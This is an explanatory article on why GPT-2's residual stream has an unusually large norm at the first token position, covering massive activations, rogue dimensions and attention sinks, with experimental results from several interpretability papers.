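# The unusually large residual-stream norm at the first token position in GPT-2

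## What is unusual about GPT-2's first position?

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its four sizes range from GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, to GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers and 1.5 billion. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks work internally, have long used it as a test subject. Like similar models, GPT-2 keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each piece of the input text and updates it at every layer. Within a few layers, the vector at the first position has a norm, or overall magnitude, many times larger than the others. The norm stays roughly that large through the middle of the network and shrinks again near the end. This happens almost regardless of which word comes first.

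### From text to residual stream

GPT-2 splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. Positions are numbered from 0, though some papers start at 1. For each position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which has 768 numbers, or coordinates, in GPT-2 small and 1,600 in GPT-2 XL. It starts as the sum of two vectors learned in training, an embedding for the token and a positional embedding for its place in the text.

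Each layer then copies information between positions with its attention part and processes each position separately with its feed-forward part, the MLP. Both parts add their output to the residual stream rather than overwriting what is already there, so a large number written by one layer stays until a later layer writes a large number of the opposite sign.

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. It is the usual measure of how large a residual stream has become.

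GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β: LayerNorm(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β. Doubling a vector leaves the output almost unchanged, so the next layer receives the proportions between coordinates but not the vector's overall size. For a vector whose mean is zero, the norm is the standard deviation times the square root of the number of coordinates (about 27.7 for GPT-2 small, exactly 40 for XL). Some researchers report the norm and others report the standard deviation.

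GPT-2 also uses a causal mask, so each position can take in information only from itself and earlier positions. As Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel note in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), position 0 attends only to itself, so its residual stream depends only on its own token and its position. Many experimenters also put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of the text. For GPT-2 they use the end-of-text token, which marks the boundary between documents. At each layer, the vector at position 0 is then the same for every input.

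### The norm layer by layer

In 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner published the measurements that later papers cite. They had GPT-4 write dozens of strings that could have come from GPT-2's training data and added a few of their own. They then ran the strings through GPT-2 XL and recorded the norm of the residual stream at every layer and position.

At ordinary positions, the norm grew very regularly, by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, for a nearly fivefold increase overall. Heimersheim and Turner's favoured explanation, which they offered as a guess, is that LayerNorm makes old information easier to mask than to cancel. Cancelling it requires a layer to write the exact negative of what an earlier layer wrote, which is difficult because the layer reads only a rescaled vector, without the original size. It is much easier for the layer to mask the old information by writing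 new information that is slightly larger.

Position 0, which held the end-of-text token, did not follow this line. Its norm rose steeply in the first layers to far above that of any other position, levelled off, and declined from around layer 35 while the others were still growing. Heimersheim and Turner called the curve a U-shape, though it is an upside-down U. They left position 0 out of their averages.

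Some inputs also contained padding, dummy tokens that bring texts of different lengths to a common length, and the norms at these positions followed the same kind of curve as at position 0. Heimersheim and Turner pointed out that position 0 and the padding positions cannot attend to other positions, so their vectors are the same every time, apart from the positional embedding. Later weights can learn to cancel a vector that never varies, even through LayerNorm. This plausibly explains why the norm can fall near the end, but not why it jumps at the start. Heimersheim and Turner said they did not know whether the shape meant anything.

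The other sizes of GPT-2 behave similarly. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, on 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. In layer 3, the norm at position 0 rose from about 500 to 3,600, and it was typically close to ten times the norm at other positions.

The published figures for GPT-2 small are more piecemeal. In an early plot by Heimersheim, the mean standard deviation of the residual stream rises from about 2 after the first layer to nearly 16 after the last, which corresponds to norms of roughly 55 and 440. The growth at ordinary positions is steeper than in XL, and faster than exponential. The best evidence that the norm at position 0 is unusually large comes from Heimersheim (2024), *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. He wanted to replace the standard deviation (σ) in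 each LayerNorm of GPT-2 small with a fixed number, which was plausible because σ varies little between inputs. The exceptions were the first token and end-of-text tokens, where σ tends to be much larger. He gave these tokens a second constant and removed it only towards the end of the procedure.

### A few coordinates carry the length

In GPT-2, the first position's norm of several thousand comes from a handful of gigantic coordinates rather than hundreds of moderately enlarged ones. Ran-Milo and colleagues looked in GPT-2 small at the contribution that the first position itself makes to the vector, apart from any word, and found that three of the 768 coordinates (138, 378 and 447) each lie more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The squared deviations of all 768 coordinates add up to 768 times the variance, and these three contribute at least 675 times the variance, or about 88%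 of the total.

The largest coordinate in the residual stream at position 0 is 447, which reaches about 3,000. Its values at later positions are typically about two orders of magnitude smaller. An MLP in one of the early layers produces most of this increase at position 0.

A made-up example shows how one such number affects the norm. Suppose that 767 coordinates each have a size of 3.6, with mixed signs. Their squares sum to about 9,940, so the norm is about 100. Adding a single coordinate of 3,000 raises the sum of squares to about 9,009,940 and the norm to about 3,002. That coordinate supplies 99.9% of the squared length, and doubling the other 767 would raise the norm only to about 3,007.

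The same example shows what LayerNorm does with such a vector. Without the large coordinate, the standard deviation is 3.6, and dividing by it turns every ordinary coordinate into 1 or −1. With the large coordinate, the standard deviation is about 108, so the ordinary coordinates shrink to 0.03 while the large one becomes nearly 28. LayerNorm removes the overall size of the vector but keeps the imbalance between coordinates, and the values that encode anything else about the token are now about thirty times smaller. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect in Llama 2 and Phi-2, where a few huge values almost entirely determine the divisor and unrelated tokens become extremely similar after normalisation.

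### Rogue dimensions and massive activations

Two years before Heimersheim and Turner's post, the linguists Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found these coordinates while testing whether cosine similarity is a sound way to compare the vectors of two words in GPT-2 and three other models. (Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.) For *All Bark and No Bite*, they took tokens from Wikipedia articles in inputs of 128 tokens, sampled 500,000 random pairs, and calculated how much each coordinate contributed to each pair's similarity score. In every model, between one and five coordinates, which they named "rogue dimensions", dominated the scores. Sun and colleagues credit the same work with observing values of up to 3,000 in GPT-2's penultimate layer, in line with the figure for coordinate 447.

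Many of the rogue dimensions respond to position 0, to the full stop, or to both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens at position 0 had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever the tokens were. At other positions, the average was 0.623. Two vectors like the made-up one above would come very close to the position 0 figure. If they shared only the coordinate of 3,000, their cosine similarity would be 0.999.

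Straight-line distance fared even worse. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the most variable coordinate from layer 8 of GPT-2, the distances between tokens computed from the remaining coordinates still explained 99% of the variation in the original distances. The figure fell to 0.7% when they deleted three coordinates, and it stayed there when they deleted two more. Plausibly, all three coordinates mark position 0, so the other two still mark it when one is removed. Ran-Milo and colleagues also arrived at three, using a different method.

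A coordinate can dominate cosine similarity without having much effect on the model's output. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed. For the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity in GPT-2, the predictions barely changed. The test provides little evidence about the early and middle layers, which make up most of the layers where the large vector is present.

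The usual term, "massive activation", comes from Sun and colleagues, who examined more than twenty language models. They use "activation" to mean one coordinate at one position, and call it massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. They describe this definition as loose, which it must be to include a value of 3,000 where a typical value is 3.6, since that ratio is only 833. Massive activations are also very rare, and Sun and colleagues counted at most four in a layer of Llama 2 7B with about 40,000 activations.

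Massive activations sound similar to outlier features, which researchers who compress models had already described. If the residual stream at some layer is pictured as a table with a row for each position and a column for each coordinate, a massive activation is a single cell, while an outlier feature is a column with large values at most positions. The threshold for "large" is a modest magnitude of 6, which Sun and colleagues took from earlier work. They found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B version, and none of these columns held a massive activation.

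They did not run that comparison on GPT-2, where the separation may be less clean. In layer 11, Timkey and van Schijndel's top three coordinates accounted for 81% of the average cosine similarity. With inputs of 128 tokens, about 98% of random pairs contain no position-0 token, so those three coordinates must be fairly large at ordinary positions too. If they are the same three that become enormous at position 0, then GPT-2 has coordinates that are elevated at every position and far larger at the first.

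Sun and colleagues also sorted models by where the massive activations occur:

| Where massive activations occur | Models |
|---|---|
| Starting token only | GPT-2, Llama 2 13B, MPT |
| Starting token and the first full stop or line break | Llama 2 7B |
| Starting token, punctuation, and some words with little meaning ("and", "of") | Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon 40B, Phi-2 |

In these models, the pattern across layers was much the same as the one Heimersheim and Turner had plotted for GPT-2 XL. The massive activations appear in the early layers, often abruptly, stay nearly constant through the middle layers, and disappear in the last ones. They also occur alongside an attention sink, meaning that later positions direct a large share of their attention to the token that has the massive activations.

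GPT-2's place in the first row, "starting token only", fits ordinary prose but is less safe for an input that joins several documents with end-of-text tokens. Heimersheim found unusually large standard deviations at end-of-text tokens as well as at the first token, and Baroni and colleagues excluded both when they computed the normal standard deviation in GPT-2. This may also partly explain the padding positions, since GPT-2 has no padding token and people commonly use end-of-text instead.

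## Which parts of the model produce the large vector?

The MLPs in GPT-2's first few layers produce the large vector in response to the learned positional embedding for position 0. Attention adds nothing from the rest of the text, because position 0 can attend only to itself.

An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, with weights that sum to 1. At position 0 there is only one vector to average, so its weight is always 1 and the queries and keys have no effect. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026; not the Sun of the 2024 paper on massive activations) derived the result for Llama-type models. Each head multiplies the normalised residual stream by two fixed matrices, so summing over all heads is the same as multiplying it by one fixed matrix. This also holds for GPT-2, with a constant added for the bias terms.

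Measurements in other models confirm that later positions don't affect the vector at position 0. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports the norm at position 0 for Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral 7B over eight prompts with the same BOS token, and the standard deviation across prompts is exactly zero at every layer listed.

### The first MLP and the effective positional encoding

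Ran-Milo and colleagues isolate the positional part of the vector with a quantity they call the effective positional encoding, or EPE. For a positional embedding p, it is

EPE = MLP(p) + p,

where MLP stands for the first layer's MLP. They feed the positional embedding through that MLP with no token attached, then add the embedding back, as the residual stream would. For position 0, the result is the vector with three huge coordinates, 138, 378 and 447.

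An MLP is not linear, so its output for the sum of a token embedding and a positional embedding is generally not the sum of its outputs for each. The EPE is only useful if it resembles the difference that the positional embedding makes when a token is present. To check this, Ran-Milo and colleagues took 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, drawn equally from film reviews, arithmetic problems and computer code. For each token embedding e and positional embedding p, they computed e + p + MLP(e + p), subtracted e + MLP(e), and compared the result with the EPE. The median cosine similarity was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at position 0.

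This test leaves out the first layer's attention and LayerNorm. With both included, the median cosine similarity at position 0 fell to 0.76, and the middle 80% of values lay between 0.67 and 0.80. Ran-Milo and colleagues take this as rough equivalence. The similarity is far above chance, since two random vectors with 768 coordinates typically score within about 0.04 of zero. But the three large coordinates make up about 88% of the EPE's squared length, so a vector that matched it in those three and was unrelated to it everywhere else would score about 0.88. The lower observed median suggests that the real first layer probably changes the balance among the large coordinates, or between them and the rest. LayerNorm may contribute, because its learned scales in the first layer shrink the coordinates that positional embeddings use most.

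### Where coordinate 447 grows

Cosine similarity ignores length, so these checks concern the vector's pattern more than its size. Most of the size appears later. Tracking coordinate 447 through each attention and MLP step of GPT-2 small shows the big jump towards 3,000 in the MLP of layer 2 (counting from 0). Ran-Milo and colleagues count from 1, but the disagreement remains after adjusting for this, because the jump is in the third layer and the EPE belongs to the first.

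A GPT-2 MLP expands its normalised input into 3,072 hidden values, applies a curve that flattens negative values almost to zero, and maps the result back to 768 coordinates. Its output at coordinate 447 is

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₃₀₇₂w₃₀₇₂ + b,

where the a's are the hidden values, the w's are their weights into coordinate 447, and b is a bias. At position 0 in the third layer, only a few hidden values are large. Those few have large weights into coordinate 447, with signs that make the terms add up, and the bias pushes the same way. The MLP has the same weights at every position, and they raise coordinate 447 at later positions too, though by far less.

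The two findings are consistent if the first layer sets the pattern and the third adds most of the size. Timkey and van Schijndel's similarity scores give some support for this order. They count the embeddings as layer 0, so their "layer 2" is the output of the second layer, where the vectors for any two tokens at position 0 already point in nearly the same direction. Ran-Milo and colleagues swapped the EPE directions of positions 0 and 1 in the first MLP's output, and this nearly eliminated the attention sink at position 0, so the later layers depend on the first layer's output.

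They also say that later MLPs process the positional signal similarly but "more weakly". If that refers to absolute size, the jump in the third layer contradicts it. Recording all three coordinates after each MLP in a single run would settle the question.

### Coordinate 138 and token frequency

Coordinate 138 is unusual in GPT-2 small's weights. In the token embeddings, its value tracks how common a token is. It is higher for tokens near the start of the vocabulary, which the tokeniser added first because they were frequent, and it correlates with token counts in a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. In many layers, the LayerNorm before the MLP also has an unusually large learned scale for this coordinate, which amplifies it in the MLP's input. One guess is that the coordinate holds a default prediction based on frequency alone.

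Positional embeddings hardly vary along coordinate 138, which suggests that the coordinate's huge value at position 0 comes from the MLP(p) term of the EPE rather than from p itself. It is unclear whether the coordinate's link with frequency is related to its role at position 0.

Which three coordinates are largest is probably an accident of training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compares three versions of Pythia-410m, an open language model, that differed only in their random seed. The top three coordinates at the sink position were 357, 130 and 966 in the first version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first version, those coordinates became the top three after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps and remained so. A second training run of GPT-2 would probably produce the same kind of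 vector, but with different large coordinates.

### Why the vector lasts and how it disappears

Once the vector is large, it stays large by default. LayerNorm shrinks it before each layer, so the layer's input is of ordinary size, and its output usually is too. In Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the middle layers' contributions to the massive coordinates were typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. In GPT-2, contributions of that relative size would change coordinate 447 by 3 to 30, from a value of 3,000. The norm in Llama-3.2-3B is also nearly constant, at 593.7 in layer 5 and 594.6 in layer 20.

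The residual connections carry the large vector to later layers. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that in a small GPT without these connections, massive activations still emerge in the early layers but largely fail to reach the later ones.

Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, examined the weights of three Llama models and one Qwen model to find out why no middle layer learns to subtract the vector. The matrices that compute queries, values and the MLP's hidden values responded unusually weakly to the massive coordinates, so the layers had no way to correct those coordinates even though their output matrices could still write to them. The effect was much weaker in the key matrices, as expected if keys use these coordinates to attract attention.

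GPT-2 may not share this weak response to the vector, because its LayerNorm scales for coordinate 138 are large, although the MLP weights applied after them could be small enough to compensate. In any model that removes the vector, the last layers cannot respond weakly to it, because they must detect it to cancel it.

Cancellation works because the vector at position 0 hardly changes from one input to another, as Heimersheim and Turner pointed out. LayerNorm reduces coordinate 447 from 3,000 to nearly 28. A late layer can multiply that 28 by about −108 and add the resulting −3,000 to the residual stream. But the layer receives only the normalized value. If the coordinate were 4,000 on some other input, the layer would still receive about 28 and subtract 3,000, leaving 1,000.

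*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) approximates a layer as x + Rx, where R is a matrix. If the layer nearly cancels a large x, then Rx must be close to −x, which makes x an eigenvector of R with a negative eigenvalue. In Llama 2 7B, Wang and colleagues found such an eigenvector in layer 31 of 32, closely aligned with the direction that all the high-norm vectors share. Sun, Canziani and colleagues looked at the outputs directly and traced the cancellation to the MLP of the same layer. Wang and colleagues list GPT-2 among the models on which they validated their findings. In GPT-2 XL, however, the norm declines gradually from around layer 35 of 48, so several layers probably contribute to the cancellation.

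A plausible reason for removing the vector is that the model has to predict the second token from position 0, and a coordinate of 3,000 would obscure most of the residual stream's information about the first token.

### When it forms in training

In runs that trained GPT-2 small from scratch on OpenWebText, massive activations and unusually large MLP output weights developed within the first 10 billion tokens. The exact timing is uncertain because the runs became unstable at around 8 billion tokens, and the activations then rose sharply. The true onset is probably earlier, since the GPT-2 reproductions that Sun and colleagues trained in 2024 already had massive activations after only about 2 billion tokens of training.

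Further training can also change the vector's size. In one run that started from the released GPT-2 small, the largest activation at position 0 fell from about 3,000 to 1,000. The cause is unknown, but starting the optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates) afresh may have contributed.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, is another candidate. McClendon and colleagues continued training a 51-million-parameter model from near the peak of its activations, and the typical coordinate at the sink position kept growing without weight decay and shrank with it. The largest coordinate was noisier and levelled off when the learning rate was constant, so the result does not fully explain a fall like GPT-2's. A closer parallel is a 7-billion-parameter Llama-type model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained. Its largest activation was 3,818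 after 100 billion tokens in one run and 1,848 after 200 billion in another. Without weight decay, it reached 12,275 after 100 billion.

The large weights into coordinate 447 survive in GPT-2 despite weight decay. McClendon and colleagues' measurements in Pythia-410m suggest that such weights persist because of how the optimiser, AdamW, scales gradients. It divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so a small gradient that keeps pointing the same way still produces a sizeable update. Without this scaling, the gradient on such weights in Pythia-410m was about a hundred times too weak to offset the decay.

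### Models without learned positional embeddings

Llama-type models have no vector that marks position 0. They encode position by rotating queries and keys, which has no effect on a token that can attend only to itself. Yet in the seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations at position 0, and the same tokens rarely did so elsewhere.

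In their explanation, attention at position 0 acts as a fixed matrix. In the early layers, this matrix turns almost any first token towards one particular direction, the trigger direction, and an early MLP responds very strongly to inputs along that direction. These MLPs multiply two sets of hidden values together, so the output grows with the square of the input's component along the trigger direction. All the massive coordinates share nearly the same trigger direction, so they become large together and keep almost fixed ratios.

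Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. The derivation assumes that the MLP's activation function leaves its inputs nearly unchanged, but they found this approximately true in only one of six models, Llama 2 7B. They trace the jump to a single coordinate at the MLP's input. In Llama-3.2-1B it is coordinate 894, which was 8.8 for the first token in one example and no more than about 1 for the other tokens. When they fed the MLP random numbers, massive activations appeared if the largest number was in coordinate 894, but not if it was in either of two other coordinates. The two accounts still overlap, since a single coordinate is also a direction, and in both, one early MLP reacts to one feature of its input.

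GPT-2's MLPs lack the multiplication, so their output grows roughly in proportion to a large input rather than with its square. Such MLPs can still produce massive activations, which reached 3,369 in a Llama-type model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained with GPT-2's kind of MLP. The more important difference is what triggers the large vector. Position 0 also attends only to itself in GPT-2, but that isn't enough to trigger it. When Ran-Milo and colleagues gave position 0 the positional embedding of position 1, the attention sink almost vanished.

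The positional account does not explain the large standard deviations that Heimersheim found at end-of-text tokens, which can occur anywhere in GPT-2's input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that full stops and line breaks in Llama-type models attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which puts them in much the same situation as a first token. End-of-text tokens in GPT-2 might do the same, which could explain their large standard deviations.

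## How does the large vector attract attention, and is its size needed?

LayerNorm divides the vector at position 0 by its standard deviation, about 108, before the vector reaches the attention heads. A coordinate of 3,000 becomes about 27.7, and one of 10 becomes roughly 0.09.

Before the learned scale and shift, the coordinates of LayerNorm's output average zero and their squares add up to 768, so no coordinate can exceed √767, or about 27.7. If the ordinary coordinates have a size of 3.6, a single large coordinate of 100 becomes 19.6, one of 300 becomes 26.3, one of 1,000 becomes 27.6 and one of 3,000 becomes 27.7. The real vector has three large coordinates that share the total, but the effect is the same. The heads therefore receive nearly the same input from position 0 whatever the text is.

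### The four terms of an attention score

Let x be a normalised residual stream. A head computes a query from the later token at position i and a key from each position j that the token can attend to:

q = xᵢW_Q + b_Q and k = xⱼW_K + b_K,

where the W's are weight matrices and the b's are learned biases. The attention score is the dot product of the two, which expands into four terms:

q · k = (xᵢW_Q) · (xⱼW_K) + (xᵢW_Q) · b_K + b_Q · (xⱼW_K) + b_Q · b_K.

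GPT-2 small divides each score by 8, the square root of the head's 64 dimensions. Softmax then raises e to the power of each result and divides by the total, so the weights sum to 1. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the weights, so the second and fourth terms drop out because they don't depend on j. In one head of layer 7, for example, the key bias turns position 0's score negative for most queries, but it lowers every other position's score by the same amount.

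The third term, b_Q · (xⱼW_K), depends only on the position that receives the attention, so it raises or lowers that position's score equally for every later token. Ran-Milo and colleagues computed this term for GPT-2 small and found that its values were clearly higher at position 0 than at any other position.

They traced this to a match between two sets of weights. For each head, b_Q and W_K combine into a fixed list of 768 numbers, and the third term is the dot product of that list with xⱼ. The numbers tend to be largest at coordinates 138, 378 and 447. Position 0's effective positional encoding, which is the positional embedding plus the first MLP's response to it, is huge at the same three coordinates, with matching signs. The key produced from this encoding points in nearly the same direction as the query bias, while the keys from other positions' encodings point away from it.

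If a token can attend to position 0 and about 30 other positions, and the others all have equal scores, a rough calculation gives position 0 56% of the attention when its score is about 29 higher than theirs before the division by 8, or about 3.6 higher after it. With a normalised coordinate of 27.7, a single weight of about 1.05 would be enough to produce this difference.

### Breaking the sink in GPT-2 small

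Ran-Milo and colleagues then changed parts of the model while it processed their 300 texts of 40 tokens. They measured how much attention position 0 received from the last 20 tokens, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11 (counting from 1). If attention were spread evenly, position 0 would receive 0.034 of it.

| Change | Attention to position 0 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Zeroing the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |
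| Zeroing the first token's embedding | 0.561 |
| Swapping the raw positional directions of positions 0 and 1 in the first MLP's output | 0.557 |
| Zeroing the key weights for coordinates 138, 378 and 447 | 0.367 |
| Skipping every MLP | 0.283 |
| Zeroing the query biases | 0.251 |
| Removing all positional embeddings | 0.099 |
| Swapping the effective positional encodings of positions 0 and 1 in the first MLP's output | 0.035 |
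| Giving position 0 the positional embedding of position 1 | 0.017 |

Attention to position 0 depends heavily on the first token's positional embedding and hardly at all on which token it is. Swapping the effective encodings changes the direction of the swapped component but not its size, and this reduces attention to position 0 to almost exactly the share it would get if attention were spread evenly. A long vector in the wrong direction therefore doesn't produce an attention sink, at least this early in the network.

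A test with repeated tokens also suggests that GPT-2's attention to the first token depends on position. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeded 0.3. In GPT-2 XL, the share was 77% on ordinary text and still 62% when the input was a single repeated token. In Mistral 7B and two Llama models, it fell from over 92% to zero. Those models add no positional embeddings, so the repeated token has the same residual stream at every position. Every position then has massive activations, and the attention spreads out. GPT-2's positional embeddings keep position 0 distinct even when all the tokens are identical.

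The query biases don't fully explain the attention, since 0.251 of it remains without them. The first of the four terms probably accounts for much of the rest. Residual streams at different later positions in GPT-2 small resemble each other, often with cosine similarities above 0.5, so their queries are similar even before the bias is added. From layer 4 onwards (counting from 0), nearly all queries have a positive dot product with the key weights for coordinate 447.

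Changing coordinate 447 directly confirms that it influences attention. On a short prompt, scaling it up slightly at position 0, just after LayerNorm, increased attention to position 0 for 99.9% of heads and later positions in layers 4 to 11. Scaling it down had the opposite effect. Scaling it before LayerNorm would not isolate its effect, because that would also change the mean and standard deviation, and with them all the other coordinates.

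Yet when the keys are computed without the three large coordinates, attention to position 0 is still 0.367. Ran-Milo and colleagues attribute the remainder to secondary contributors that they did not identify. One candidate is that LayerNorm shrinks everything else at position 0. Without the three coordinates, little remains in the key except its bias, so the two terms of the attention score that matter are close to zero. A score near zero can still be the highest if the other positions have negative scores, and in GPT-2 small the keys at later positions do mostly point away from the queries.

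### Small keys and even smaller contributions

The residual stream vector at position 0 is unusually long, but in the middle layers of GPT-2 small its keys and values are much shorter than those at other positions. Gu and colleagues found the same in Llama 3 8B. The first token still attracts attention because its key, unlike the others, points in roughly the same direction as the queries. Attention scores depend on the dot product of query and key, which is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the small angle more than makes up for the short key.

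Because the value at position 0 is short, a head that attends mostly to that position copies very little, even though its attention weights still sum to 1. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on position 0, where the value has a length of 0.1, and the remaining 10% on a token whose value has a length of 1. The first contribution has a length of 0.09 and the second 0.1. Without the sink, the second token could have contributed ten times as much.

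### What the sink may be for

Many researchers think that this ability to do nothing is the purpose of the sink. An attention head often specialises, for instance in one grammatical relation, and for many tokens it has nothing relevant to find, but softmax still makes it distribute 100% of its attention. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that the first token is the natural place for this unneeded attention because the causal mask makes it the only token that every token can attend to. To test this, they trained a GPT-2 model in which all tokens could attend to any of the first ten. One of the ten still became the sink, but each was equally likely to.

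*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero et al., 2025) gives a related reason. Each attention layer mixes information between positions, and too much mixing over many layers would make the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. Attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero slows this mixing. This explains why it might be useful for a head to do nothing, so it complements the first account more than it competes with it.

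Sun and colleagues instead describe massive activations as biases, constants that the model adds regardless of the input. They split the attention output in Llama 2 7B into the part from the sink tokens and the part from all other tokens, and found that the sink part was almost identical for every token. In Llama 2 13B, they changed the massive activations only in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) from 4.88 to 5,729, while setting them to their average values left it at 4.88. Zeroing the same number of typical activations did no harm either.

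The averaging test is good evidence that the exact values carry no information about the text. The zeroing test is harder to interpret, because setting the huge coordinates to zero also stops the normalisation step from shrinking the others. The keys and values at the first position then contain content that later layers don't normally receive from there. The collapse shows that a trained model depends on these coordinates, but a model trained without them might do just as well.

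Gu and colleagues trained Llama-type models of about 60 million parameters to test whether the sink absorbs surplus attention or serves to add a constant to the head's output. They gave each head an extra learned key that belongs to no token and fixed its value at zero, so attention to it adds nothing to the output. Without the extra key, the first token was a sink in 18% of heads. With it, the sink on the first token disappeared, and the extra key became a sink in 73% of heads. Prediction quality was unchanged. Adding an extra value without a key, which simply adds a constant to the head's output, left the sink on the first token. When they fixed the extra key's value at a large vector instead of zero, the sink moved back to the first token. These results favour the explanation that the sink lets a head do nothing over the explanation that it serves to add a constant.

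### Training GPT-2 without a reason for a sink

Sun and colleagues had already tried a similar change in GPT-2. They trained three versions, which performed equally well. The standard version and one with a dedicated sink token in front of every text both developed massive activations. The third version, which had an extra learned key and value in each attention head, did not. Its largest activations grew gradually with depth instead.

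The sink token probably failed to prevent massive activations because it starts as an embedding and passes through the same layers as any other token, so the model still has to build its distinctive keys from its residual stream. An extra key does not have to be built from the residual stream. Gu and colleagues saw the same contrast in their Llama-type models, where a learned sink token acquired massive activations and an extra key removed them, but extra values alone did not.

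Kaul and colleagues changed the softmax itself. Their version, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

weight of position j = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + Σ exp(s)).

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator is equivalent to adding a position whose score is always 0 and whose value vector is zero, since e to the power of 0 is 1. If 30 tokens all have a score of −5, their weights add up to only 17%, so the head contributes little even without a sink.

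They combined this with a new optimiser, OrthoAdam. Adam, the usual optimiser, scales the gradient for each weight separately, which can favour growth in particular coordinates. OrthoAdam first rotates the gradients by a fixed random matrix, applies the same scaling, and rotates the update back. The table shows their results for GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. The activation columns show each layer's largest value, averaged over layers.

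| Training | First token gets the most attention | Largest activation at position 0 | Largest activation elsewhere | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.7% | 7,018 | 1,015 | 22.9 |
| Softmax-1 | 2.4% | 1,134 | 968 | 22.7 |
| OrthoAdam | 42.4% | 4,285 | 433 | 23.1 |
| Both | 1.9% | 318 | 262 | 22.8 |

Kaul and colleagues conclude that first-token attention and large activations are unrelated problems, but their results support this only for positions after the first. At those positions, softmax-1 removes the attention sink and barely changes the largest activations. At position 0, it cuts the largest activation by 84%, to about the same level as elsewhere. With OrthoAdam alone, the largest activation at position 0 is still about ten times that at other positions, compared with seven times in the standard model. So the excess at position 0 depends on the sink, although the optimiser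 contributes to large activations in general.

These models use different normalisation from OpenAI's GPT-2 and lack biases in their feed-forward layers, so the sizes are not directly comparable with GPT-2's, but the rows can still be compared with each other. In a separate set of shorter runs, removing the biases from GPT-2's linear layers reduced first-token dominance only from 33% to 31%, and removing positional embeddings as well reduced it to 20%. The biases and positional embeddings are both central to the sink in the released GPT-2 small, but a model trained without them still develops one by another mechanism.

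Sinks also mostly disappear when attention weights don't have to sum to 1. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which gives each position a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. In models with 1 billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, and there were no massive activations. The loss (prediction error) was slightly higher, at 3.10 instead of 3.07. In smaller models, dividing the sigmoid weights by their total brought the sink back.

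### Can there be a sink without the size?

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that sinks are caused by massive activations, which make the first token's vector almost identical across inputs, and not by softmax. In Qwen3-4B, the massive activation appears in the MLP of layer 7. Masking some of the first token's coordinates before attention in later layers weakened the sink but did not remove it.

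This explanation fits a trained GPT-2 small, where disrupting the vector at position 0 also disrupts the sink, but it doesn't explain why training produces the vector. Softmax-1 and the extra keys change only the attention step, yet the massive activations at position 0 shrink or disappear. Shi and colleagues' results also raise a timing problem, because they observed a sink in the attention part of layer 7, which runs before the MLP that creates the massive activation. They attribute this sink to a vector whose direction has already become rigid, but that means the direction produces a sink before the vector becomes large.

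A modified GPT-2 small called bos_override provides the clearest evidence that the large norm is not needed. After each MLP, it replaces the residual stream at position 0 with a learned vector specific to that layer. Later tokens still attended strongly to position 0, even though the coordinates of the residual stream there stayed between −3 and 3. A few coordinates dominated the learned vectors, so after LayerNorm they closely resembled the normalized vector at position 0 in a standard GPT-2. The model reached a loss below 3 within 14 billion training tokens, but the standard runs became unstable, so it is unclear whether the change improves or harms the model.

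Moving the normalisation step has a similar effect. Gu and colleagues trained a Llama-type model that normalises the residual stream after each addition, instead of normalising only each layer's input. It had sinks in 13.5% of heads, compared with 18.2% in the usual design. The vectors passed between layers had no massive activations, though large values still appeared just before the normalisation step. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also report that changing the normalisation can suppress massive activations while preserving sinks, and that suppressing either one does not necessarily make the model worse at predicting text.

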